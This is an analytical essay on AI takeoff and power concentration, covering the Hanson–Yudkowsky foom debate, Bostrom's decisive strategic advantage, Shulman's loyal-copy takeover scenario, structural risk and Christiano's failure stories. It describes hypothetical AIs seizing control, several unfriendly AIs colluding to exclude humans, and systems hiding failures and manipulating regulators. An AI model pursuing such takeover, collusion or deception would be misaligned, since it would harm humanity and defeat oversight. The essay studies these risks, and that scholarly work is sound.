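# From the Hanson–Yudkowsky foom debate to multipolar accounts of AI risk

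## The 2008 debate: could one AI project outrun everyone else?

The AI-foom debate was an exchange of blog posts in late 2008 about how advanced artificial intelligence would arrive and who would hold the power it brings. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and answered each other there almost daily for several weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a selection of the comments, which include some of the sharpest exchanges.

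Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Three questions about a takeoff are easy to confuse. How fast does AI improve? Does the resulting power end up concentrated in one project or spread across many? If things go badly, does the harm come from an AI's goals or from the pressures that many competing actors put on one another? Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, the whole economy could speed up enormously without any one project getting far ahead, and one company could still end up in charge after a slow takeoff.

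"Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a takeoff that is both fast, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and local, with one project or system pulling far ahead of everyone else. By the end, the AI could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. Hanson objected to the claim that takeoff would be local, whereas most critics, Yudkowsky remarked in his post "Recursive Self-Improvement", objected to the speed.

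In "Setting the Stage", Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it "friendly", which for Yudkowsky meant having goals and behavior that are good for people. They differed modestly over how it would be built. Hanson expected brain emulations (working software copies of particular human brains) to come first, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write a mind directly. They disagreed most over whether one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave this less than a 1% chance and read Yudkowsky as giving it more than 10%. Two weeks later Yudkowsky called a fast, local jump "likely" at some point, so the real gap was probably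 wider than those figures suggest.

### Yudkowsky's argument from feedback

Yudkowsky credited the basic idea, a smart machine that makes itself smarter, to the mathematician I. J. Good. His own version starts from the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection and human thought are both examples. Car parts shuffled at random would almost never form a car that drives, so a process that produces working cars is doing something very improbable. The degree of improbability is a rough measure of the process's power.

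"Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" then separates the things a process produces (the object level) from the process itself (the meta level). Natural selection produced cats, but cats don't change how natural selection works. Occasionally a product does change the process, as when sexual reproduction changed the way selection combines genes. Yudkowsky thought that rare events of this kind divide the history of life into its major epochs. Similarly, people invented writing and science, which changed how they use their brains, but the brain itself stayed much as it was when farming began. He called this a protected meta level, meaning that the products accumulate and make further products easier to create, while the thing that produces them stays the same.

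An AI that could redesign itself would have no such protection. If someone asks a capable AI to write a chess program, the AI is no smarter afterwards. But if someone asks it for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and its own memory uses the old method, it can install the answer in itself and start its next task with a better mind. This is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the design of AI and each gain speeds up the next.

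Yudkowsky illustrated the effect with a bond. Let y be the total return so far and t the time. If the holder spends the interest each year, the return arrives at a constant rate m:

dy/dt = m, so y = mt

That is a straight line. If the holder buys more bonds with the interest, the rate of return is proportional to what has already accumulated:

dy/dt = my, so y = y₀eᵐᵗ

where y₀ is the starting amount. The curve is now exponential, doubling every (ln 2)/m years. On a 100-dollar bond paying 10%, thirty years of interest comes to 300 dollars if the holder spends it and about 1,645 dollars if the holder reinvests it annually. The bond is the same in both cases, and only the connection between output and input has changed.

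Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would have a threshold, which bonds do not. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach that threshold between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers. With k at 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let the reaction run for twenty-eight minutes, long enough for fourteen doublings, or a factor of about 16,000. With k at 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. So even when the underlying process is smooth, a small addition can completely change how the system behaves.

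The same k explains why self-improving software had so far stalled. Yudkowsky's deliberately generous example is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to itself. The first pass gives a 20% speedup, the second brings the total to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and the total levels off at 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2 and the series converges. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, got further. It worked by rules of thumb, including rules for revising its own rules, and it won a championship at the war game Traveller before it too stopped improving.

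Yudkowsky noted that an AI's k would not be a fixed number, because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He also doubted that anyone could solve equations like the ones above and get a description of a real AI, so his conclusion was qualitative. Evolution shaped brains, brains devised methods, methods produced knowledge, and knowledge solved problems. He argued that if the end of that chain fed back into its beginning, the process should either fizzle or explode. It would pass through what he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole" only if it followed exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

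The mathematics alone doesn't make the keyhole for gradual growth narrow. Suppose each improvement makes the next somewhat harder to find, so that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the progress so far: dy/dt = m√y. Then y eventually grows with the square of time, which is neither a flatline nor an explosion, and a whole family of similar curves behaves the same way. Ruling them out requires evidence that returns don't diminish, and Yudkowsky took his from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Evolution, under roughly constant selection pressure, kept producing better brains at a steady or rising pace. This is real evidence against a barrier just below human level. It is much weaker evidence about engineers,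 or about an AI editing its own code. Yudkowsky did list as a loophole the possibility that intelligent design meets diminishing returns where evolution did not, though he thought it contrived.

Yudkowsky also had reasons to expect a jump that don't depend on recursive self-improvement. In "Hard Takeoff" he imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas software might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

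### Hanson's argument from past growth

Hanson also expected very rapid change. He saw long history as a series of steady growth modes, each replaced with little warning by a much faster one: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000, and industry about 200. By his account, farming raised the growth rate by two orders of magnitude. Judging by the earlier transitions, another would be substantially overdue within a century. That transition would take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to month. Even with monthly doubling, output would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. Hanson put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

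But this forecast was about an economy in which many firms and countries buy from and copy one another. Hanson's "Fund UberTool?" illustrated what he found odd about the alternative by describing an imaginary company that finds a set of tools useful for improving one another. UberTool improves the tools in repeated cycles, keeps the improvements private, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

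The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for thinking, then use those tools to build better ones. Engelbart's team had the right idea early and the skill to pursue it. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But they did not take over, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

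Yudkowsky replied that a word processor helps with typing, but most of the work of writing is not typing, so an apparent 20% gain may be only a 2% gain in the part that leads to new inventions. The team also depended on everyone else. If a group makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity adds half a percent to its overall pace. This arithmetic supports Hanson for every ordinary company, and Yudkowsky accepted that. But he made an exception for a tool that is itself a mind and can take over more and more of the labor that the outside world now supplies. Hanson had already argued against this kind of exception in a 1999 essay. He thought futurists habitually overrate self-sufficiency, in space colonies and desktop factories as much as in AI, because they underrate how much modern productivity depends on a worldwide division of labor.

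In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson considered what determines the size of a leader's margin, starting with firms that compete to make the next lawnmower or cell phone. The margin grows if competitors start with unequal resources, if past wins help with future ones, or if the design is "lumpy", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. It shrinks if information leaks, if competitors share standards that help them use the leaks, or if they need inputs from each other. In Hanson's account, the first living things left no trace of any rivals, whereas the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads, mainly because others could copy them.

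Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several more, including how differently the competitors are designed and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He focused mostly on those two and on how a competitor's past gains help it improve itself, and he thought these three factors explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. He and Hanson then disagreed about which precedent fits AI. Yudkowsky thought humans would be no more able to copy an AI than chimpanzees were to copy the human brain, since nobody can install a better cortical algorithm in their own head. Hanson replied that other AIs could, and asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the rest in a society with several of them. Yudkowsky expected different projects to build minds so differently that little would carry over. Both his view and Hanson's expectation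 that discoveries would leak were guesses about engineering.

The debate rested on a dispute over method. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that researchers had already tried out on many cases, and for innovation and growth those came from economics. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things", he wrote. He also thought Yudkowsky's framework fit history poorly. If meta-level changes drive the big accelerations in growth, writing should have driven the rise of farming, and science the rise of industry. Yet few early farmers could write, and what they wrote didn't help much with farming. Yudkowsky protested that he had never meant to predict when growth spurts happen, and that inventions that aren't meta-level can also have huge effects. Hanson asked why, in that case, he should expect the next meta-level change to cause a growth spurt.

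This criticism is fair. Yudkowsky could still say that no earlier change had completely closed the loop of self-improvement, so the past can't tell us much about one that does. But this leaves very little evidence to test his theory against, which was Hanson's original complaint. Hanson's own series has only about four transitions, and in the most recent ones all the innovators were humans whose brains ran at the same speed. Yudkowsky's "The Weak Inside View" argued that if engineers thought a million times faster, technology should advance faster than past trends suggest, whatever the exact number. Neither method supports a confident forecast of how far ahead one project could get.

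### Cyc, and whether minds are lumpy

The first project to get a few deep design choices right could leap ahead if a mind depends on those choices, but not if it depends on a mass of detail. Hanson later compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many small things right and don't suddenly get better because of a grand theory.

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this using the example of Cyc, the project Lenat turned to after Eurisko. Lenat had concluded that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. He planned to have people enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system had enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson found this reasonable and argued that if people overrate architecture, they also overrate the chance that a clever architecture will start a foom.

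Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. His test was to replace every English name in a program with a random symbol and see what the program could still do. He argued that Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play exactly as before, while Cyc would be left with some simple mathematics, because only the English labels connected its entries to the world. Hanson objected that scrambling every word a person speaks or hears would ruin that person's conversation too, and conversation is a real ability. Yudkowsky also thought Eurisko had stalled because it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that makes a whole range of problems easier at once.

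Hanson and Yudkowsky could both have been partly right. Yudkowsky's test gives good reason to doubt that a system understands the sentences typed into it, but it doesn't show that a system that does understand could work with little content. Whether ability depends more on content or on design affects how easily one project could outrun the rest, because rivals can often gather or copy a body of knowledge, while a secret design insight might stay with one team for longer. AI did not end up advancing by the route either man favored, or by Cyc's.

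### Winner-take-all

By the end of November the debate had moved from what one AI project could do to how people would act if they expected one to outrun the rest. In "Total Tech Wars" Hanson observed that any new technology can look like a war, since some people gain more from it than others. If a group believes that its rivals are committed to total victory, it will refuse to share, suppress dissent at home and put everything into winning, which gives its rivals good reason to do the same. He wrote that a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". He therefore wanted a specific reason to think AI different from other big technologies, and he worried that loose talk about winning could itself do damage.

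Yudkowsky disliked the phrase, which he thought more inflammatory than anything he had written. His reply set out three possible landscapes for a technology.

| Landscape | If projects share their advances | If they keep them secret |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Steep | Nobody dominates | One project pulls ahead and dominates |
| Cliffs | One project can still dominate | One project can dominate |

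Expectations can decide whether one project wins only in the steep landscape. Projects there that trust each other share their discoveries and stay roughly even, but if they fear each other they keep their work secret and one of them wins. In the smooth landscape, even a project that keeps its discoveries to itself can't get far ahead. In a landscape with cliffs, a project may trade honestly for years and then make one more discovery that gives it the option of taking over. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology (manufacturing with atomic precision) in the steep landscape and AI in the one with cliffs.

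The scheme is clear, and it shows what Hanson has to assume in his warning for expectations to create a winner. Placing AI among the cliffs requires the whole argument for foom, which Hanson replied he had yet to see made. The scheme also covers only who wins. People who wrongly believe in a cliff can still race, cut corners or attack one another. Hanson made this point a day later, when he argued that if AIs cannot easily take over the world, projects which announce that theirs will do so could provoke a serious conflict for nothing.

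Whether an AI with a decisive lead would take over depends on its goals. Yudkowsky pictured an unfriendly AI in that position that values trading with humanity at 10 and taking everything at 1,000, so it takes everything. An AI with other goals might hold the same power and leave people alone. Yudkowsky was quite favorable to the right kind of singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one effective decision-making agency at the top. His "Singletons Rule OK" described the alternative as a future in which countless powers waste most of the universe's resources on seizing and defending territory. Hanson agreed that a well-chosen singleton might be desirable, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one.

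Yudkowsky's fears did not strictly require a single winner, either. In a comment under "Total Nano Domination", he considered many unfriendly AIs that advance at the same pace and trade improvements with each other. They might reach a compromise that excludes humans, take off together and consume the biosphere. This would be as bad for people as a single AI winning, because none of the AIs would have goals that include people. Hanson counted on leaks and trade between AI projects to keep any leader in check, but they would not prevent this outcome.

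According to Dai and Crowley's online overview of the dispute, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two debated the same themes again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, changed the terms of the dispute more than that debate did. Hanson had complained in 2008 that accounts of a sudden takeoff were "pretty hand-wavy" next to what growth economists usually work out. The report recast the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking a mind gets back when it uses its thinking to build better minds. Yudkowsky treated the size of that return as an open problem.

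## One dominant power or many: Bostrom in 2014 and Hanson in 2016

### Takeoff speed

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, put a similar unknown at the bottom of a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a lot of effort achieves little. Bostrom called the formula qualitative, since nobody had specified how to measure its terms. It is still useful because it separates two reasons a takeoff might be fast: the system may have become easier to improve, or more effort may be going into it.

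Bostrom defines takeoff as the period between a machine matching an ordinary adult in general intellectual ability and its far exceeding all of present humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He chose these cases because people could respond differently in each. In a slow takeoff, they would have time to train experts and negotiate treaties. In a moderate one, governments could only use institutions they already had, and in a fast one everything would depend on earlier preparations. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he admitted that nothing so big had ever happened so quickly.

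Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might drop around human level. One missing insight might hold a project back for years and then, once found, let it jump past human level. Or a machine might read with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at computer speed, and finish the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Hardware could also help. If the first human-level program ran on a PC, a million dollars would buy it thousands of times as much computing power. The boosts from reading and hardware look smaller now than they did in 2014. Developers trained language models on much of the internet before the models could do most skilled work. The leading models also run in very large data centers, and Bostrom acknowledged that a program already running on a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale up.

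Optimization power should rise too. At first it comes mostly from people, who work harder and spend more as a project shows promise. At what Bostrom called the crossover, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. In his example, I is intelligence, c is a constant amount of outside effort, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Before the AI helps,

dI/dt = cI

so intelligence doubles at a steady rate, which he set at once every 18 months. The AI's own effort, which he took to equal I, then changes the equation to

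dI/dt = (c + I)I

Intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months after the crossover, where I = c. It has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, and at month 18 the formula gives infinity. Bostrom expected physical limits to prevent growth from following the formula that far.

This result depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes. If the AI supplies all the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, concludes that growth toward infinity at a finite date is harder to get than recent economics-inspired models suggest. Growth can also be faster than exponential without heading for such a date. The paper emphasizes how long each trip around the feedback loop takes. Bostrom's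 equations leave out this delay because they let every gain feed into the next one instantly.

### From a head start to world control

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. The faster the takeoff, the larger the advantage a given head start provides. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two projects follow the same exponential path, six months apart. The middle column of the table gives the leader's advantage if nothing leaks, and the last column gives it if the follower can copy whatever the leader had a month ago.

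| Capability doubles every | Six months behind, no leakage | Copying takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.4 times | 1.06 times |
| Month | 64 times | 2 times |
| Week | 67 million times | About 20 times |

Copying limits the leader's advantage to the progress it can make in the time rivals take to copy it. If copying speeds up as much as development does, the faster pace doesn't increase that advantage.

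To see how long technological leads last, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted. The gaps ranged from one month for putting a person in space to five years for missiles with several independently targeted warheads, with 49 months for the atomic bomb. Spying often helped whoever was behind. Bostrom concluded that two projects would almost certainly not go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several probably would if the takeoff was slow.

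Bostrom also thought that a project too far behind the leader might be unable to copy it, because it might no longer understand what it was trying to copy, much as a cyclist who falls too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. And if an AI does its own research, a rival has no disgruntled employees to hire or bribe.

If two projects grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by the same multiple, but if the growth rate rises over time, the gap widens. Bostrom imagined a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. So a moderate takeoff could produce a single winner even if two projects were going through it at the same time.

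Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, included a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical lead still does less research than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A commenter objected that the team could focus on a decisive target, such as the world's armies, or steal what it needed. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than to let the firm seize theirs.

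Christiano's estimate provides a check on the table. If capability translated directly into output, a factor of 64 would leave his small team far short. But a project that commanded 1% of world output would need only about a hundredfold gain, or seven doublings, to match world output. The argument for a decisive lead is therefore much stronger for a superpower's national project than for a small team.

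A power capable of dominating the world might choose not to. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favored launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the United States instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, which Stalin rejected. Bostrom argued that an AI might be less restrained. People rarely bet everything they own on a coin toss to double it, because they value additional wealth less as they get richer. An AI whose goals always benefit from more resources might take the bet.

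### A world with many powers

Most of *Superintelligence* concerns a single dominant power, but Bostrom gave one chapter to multipolar outcomes, beginning with how machines affect wages. Machines have long raised human wages by making workers more productive. Once they can replace workers entirely, no employer has to pay a person more than the machine costs, and that may be less than a person needs to live on.

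Bostrom compared this to what happened to horses. Carriages and plows made them more useful, and then cars and tractors replaced them. The US horse population fell to about 2 million in the early 1950s, though it has since recovered to nearly 10 million because richer Americans like to ride. Similarly, wealthy people might still pay for human service because they prefer it. Unlike horses, people also own capital and can vote for governments that redistribute income.

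In *Superintelligence 17*, another reading-group post, Grace quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected smart machines always to complement human labor. He thought people who worked well with machines would grow rich and hire everyone else as coaches, companions and other personal servants. Grace found it hard to see how a person could earn more than a machine's running costs once the machine could do everything a person can. Cowen's examples show that some jobs may still pay more than that because customers want a human, but not that there would be enough of these jobs for everyone.

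Population growth also makes redistribution harder. A population of digital minds could double in minutes, until it used up the available hardware. If every new mind had a claim on a common fund, the groups that copied themselves fastest would absorb the fund and everyone would end up at subsistence. Bostrom thought private property could partly prevent this, since a family or state that limited its numbers could keep its wealth. Human owners might grow richer while their share of the economy shrank toward zero. But this only works if property rights hold, and Bostrom worried that more capable machines would find ways to take what people owned.

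He also asked whether the machines' lives would be good. Employers could copy a well-trained digital worker each morning and erase the copy at night, which would be cheaper than letting it sleep. They could also set its mood, so its happiness would depend on which moods were most productive. Bostrom said nobody knew whether those moods would be pleasant.

Competition might go further and break minds up. Workers would first outsource arithmetic to a specialized module, then conversation, and finally their decisions, and the resulting economy might contain no conscious beings at all. Bostrom called it "a Disneyland without children". He also didn't expect evolution to preserve art or humor. If these persist partly because they are hard-to-fake signals of health or status, a cheap audit could replace them as signals. One reader in Grace's group asked why men don't already court women with certified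 accounts of their wealth and fitness. The objection is fair, since it suggests that people's habits can outlast their usefulness as signals, but it offers little reassurance about minds that employers can edit and select for output.

### How many powers could still become one

Bostrom thought a multipolar world might not stay multipolar. A second technological leap might give one power the decisive lead that the first leap didn't. Suppose two projects emerge from the takeoff a few days apart. If research now runs thousands of times faster, that gap may be enough for the leader to develop a decisive new technology. An attacker might also have less to fear from retaliation, because digital minds can keep backups.

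A singleton could also form by agreement. Rivals would have good reason to avoid wars and reckless research, but they would need to check that nobody was cheating. Lie detectors might help, although Bostrom noted that a leader could beat them by ordering a secret program and then erasing her own memory of the order. If the parties prevented cheating by creating an agency strong enough to enforce the agreement against any of them, that agency would itself be a singleton.

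Bargaining might be difficult even for very intelligent agents. If one AI could prove that it had bound itself to reject any deal giving it less than 99% of the gains, the others would have to accept 1% or get nothing. They could guard against this by binding themselves first to refuse unfair offers. Bostrom hoped they would settle on some norm of fairness but couldn't say which outcome to expect.

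### Could obedient copies take over?

Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate, had already proposed another route to a singleton. He was responding to Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted. The post described brain emulation, the AI scenario Hanson understood best. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to make the first emulation once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He couldn't see how the winner would be much more than a year ahead. The winner would start selling emulations as soon as they cost less than human workers, and rivals would soon catch up. He thought a leading country might at most dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

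Shulman replied that a government could scan the brains of a few able and loyal people, then make millions of copies. It could test the copies exhaustively and regularly restore them from saved versions so that their loyalties didn't drift. The copies could staff its research program, army and police. A state with that much dependable labor could take over the world.

In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", he also explained how the copies would speed up research. Let s be the researcher-years spent on improving emulations so far, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

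ds/dt = h · e(s)

Each improvement raises e, which provides more researchers to make the next one. Shulman expected a large increase in hardware to set off an explosion. In the equation with h fixed, however, ten times the hardware only makes the same history unfold ten times faster. Whether progress levels off or explodes depends on how e changes with s. Moving from thousands of human researchers to millions of emulated ones could still create an enormous lead in a short time.

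Hanson answered that profit-seeking projects would choose people to scan based on their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. He doubted that copies would stay united enough to support a strong cartel, pointing out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also thought Shulman had overlooked opportunity cost. A company that uses its own emulations for research gives up the money it could make by renting them out, so making them itself doesn't make them cheap to use. Shulman replied that the company would be the only one with a cost-effective design, and that selling early would give that monopoly away. In any case, he expected governments to nationalize the project.

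Hanson was right about opportunity cost in an ordinary market, but a government that wants power more than revenue may willingly forgo the rent. His point about quarreling twins is also weaker against a state that can test its copies and reset them every day. But Shulman's scenario requires a state to keep its method secret long enough to build this workforce. He noted that companies such as Google often keep technical secrets for at least a few months and that militaries have kept many for much longer. He conceded, however, that the Manhattan Project had struggled to keep secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism. Bostrom later adopted Shulman's idea, calling a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared goal a "superorganism". He noted that the members need not all be copies of one person if they share the same goal.

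### The Age of Em

Hanson developed his scenario at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for a brain emulation. He assumed that ems would arrive within about a century, before any other kind of AI could do most human jobs. People could copy ems and run them at different speeds, but wouldn't understand them well enough to redesign them much. He also assumed a competitive world without strong global regulation. He then applied standard results from economics, physics, computer science and other fields to work out what an em society would be like. He presented this as a forecast of what would happen if nobody coordinated to prevent it, and kept most of his judgment of it until the end of the book.

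In Hanson's baseline case, the economy doubles every month or so. The typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, and bosses often run faster than the ems they manage. Employers want only the most productive workers and can copy them without limit, so most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand humans. With so many copies competing, wages fall to about what it costs to run an em. Ems work most of the time, and many are short-lived copies made for a single task. Copies of the same person form clans whose members trust one another and act together in business and politics. Hanson's scenario includes some of the solidarity Shulman had warned about, but within many competing clans.

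Ordinary humans lose their jobs almost at once and live mostly outside the em cities. Those who own shares or land can become very rich, because their assets grow with the em economy, while those with no savings, insurance or charity to support them may starve. Hanson expected ems to respect human property because they would rely on the same laws and financial institutions. The era lasts perhaps a year or two before something else replaces it, but an em running a thousand times faster than a human experiences that as one or two thousand years.

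Bostrom also expected an era of human-like emulations to be short, and he and Hanson described it in similar terms, including subsistence wages and workers who exist for a day. They disagreed more about how much minds would change. Hanson thought emulations would stay recognizably human throughout the era because brains are hard to redesign, while Bostrom expected millions of fast emulated researchers to overcome that difficulty quite soon. Hanson thought most emulations would find their lives worth living, and he compared readers' discomfort with their world to what a forager or farmer might feel about ours. Bostrom feared that competition would remove what makes a life worth living. Much of their disagreement about value therefore depends on whether competition would only select among human minds or also change them.

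The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raised this problem in his 2016 review of the book on Slate Star Codex. He admired the book's ambition but thought the future it described was not strange enough. He doubted that people would settle for choosing hard workers if they could edit minds to change motivation directly. He also thought the process might continue until nothing human was left, a worry he soon extended to automated companies that trade only with one another. Hanson's own figures make it hard for him to reply that the changes would take longer than a year or two, because fast emulated researchers could do thousands of years of work on the problem in that much calendar time.

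### Machine learning arrived first

Hanson's case for ems depended on other kinds of AI developing slowly. He had asked AI researchers how far their own specialties had come toward human ability in the previous twenty years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10%. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, long enough for emulation to come first. Instead, systems trained on large amounts of data learned to write, program and do research while brain emulation was still far from working. Hanson was wrong about which technology would come first, so the book's account of em society is much less convincing as a prediction.

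Some of the economics in *The Age of Em* doesn't depend on brain emulation. If trained AI systems can do a job and are cheap to copy, they put the same pressure on wages, and people who own capital still do much better than people who live by their labor. But the limited supply of excellent human templates, the need for rest and friendship between clans no longer matter. The difficulty of editing a brain doesn't matter either, because developers change their models all the time.

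This also alters the dispute between Hanson and Shulman. A company can run millions of copies of one model and restore any of them to a saved state, as Shulman imagined, without finding a loyal person to scan. But a rival who steals the model's files gets the same workforce, which favors Hanson's expectation of leaks. An em also begins with the values of a particular person, whom others can get to know before the scan, whereas the developers of a trained model have to instill its goals and then find out whether they succeeded.

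## Catastrophe without a single AI taking over: 2019 to 2021

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, advanced through many visible steps during the 2010s. By early 2019 companies were selling face recognition and translation and testing self-driving cars, and nearly twenty countries had adopted national AI plans. With so many groups publishing and competing, it was harder to imagine one project leaving everyone behind without warning, and writers on AI risk began to describe disasters that didn't depend on such a lead. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson wrote that many people now said they were less worried about foom but had new worries just as serious.

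Paul Christiano had doubted in 2014 that a small team could outcompete the world. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he gave slow takeoff a testable definition, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now takes roughly twenty years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth on record. Christiano expected very powerful AI, which might raise growth to 50% a year, to come before incredibly powerful AI, which might raise it to 100%, probably with years between them. He added that AI would therefore have a large impact sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay in 2021, thought this framing disingenuous.

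The definition covers only speed, not who ends up with power. An AI could become impossible to control before it had much effect on world output.

Christiano explained his doubts about foom in a 2021 interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan. In his example, human researchers double the productivity of AI systems every year. When the AIs become as good as those researchers, they amount to a second research team, so the next doubling takes perhaps six months rather than a week. By then AI would also be one of the world's most important industries. That six-month doubling is about as fast as the first doubling after the crossover in Bostrom's example, so the disagreement is mostly about how quickly later doublings get shorter. Christiano's best guess was that it would take one to five years to go from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labor obsolete. He thought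 Yudkowsky might say one month.

In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. He described it as a growing collection of services, each built for a limited task. Together, the services could automate even AI research, though none would need long-term goals of its own.

### Structural risk

A world of many AI systems can still go wrong through accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road, or misuse, such as a criminal using AI to fake a voice and commit fraud. Most policy analysts were using these two categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both direct attention to the last step before the harm, and they added a third category, structural risk, which arises from the incentives and relations among actors. A risk is structural to the extent that changing one actor's behavior would barely change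 it. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

AI can change the structure in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI makes it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a country may fear losing its weapons in a first strike. In a crisis, that country has a reason to escalate first, even if it only wants to defend itself. Its rival knows this and has a reason to act even sooner. The resulting war might not involve AI-controlled weapons, yet AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was.

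Structure also influences AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. But investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure. A national regulator can reduce that pressure for every company at once, but no such regulator exists for countries deciding whether to automate their weapons.

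The Uber crash was also an accident, so the categories overlap. Almost any disaster has some structural cause, and calling a risk structural gives little information about how likely it is. The label is more useful for deciding what to do, since it suggests changing the rules for everyone when changing one person's behavior won't help. In the nuclear example, the AI works as intended and nobody misuses it in any obvious way, which separates harm from the goals of AI systems more clearly than anything in the 2008 debate.

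### What failure looks like

Christiano still worried about the goals of AI systems. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he wrote that the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage, was probably wrong. He described two other ways things could go badly if people fail at what he calls intent alignment, building AI that tries to do what its users want.

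The first begins with the limits of trial and error. A campaign can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes people far better at tasks where they can quickly test what works. A police force could use it to reduce complaints, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. Companies could also use it to raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators.

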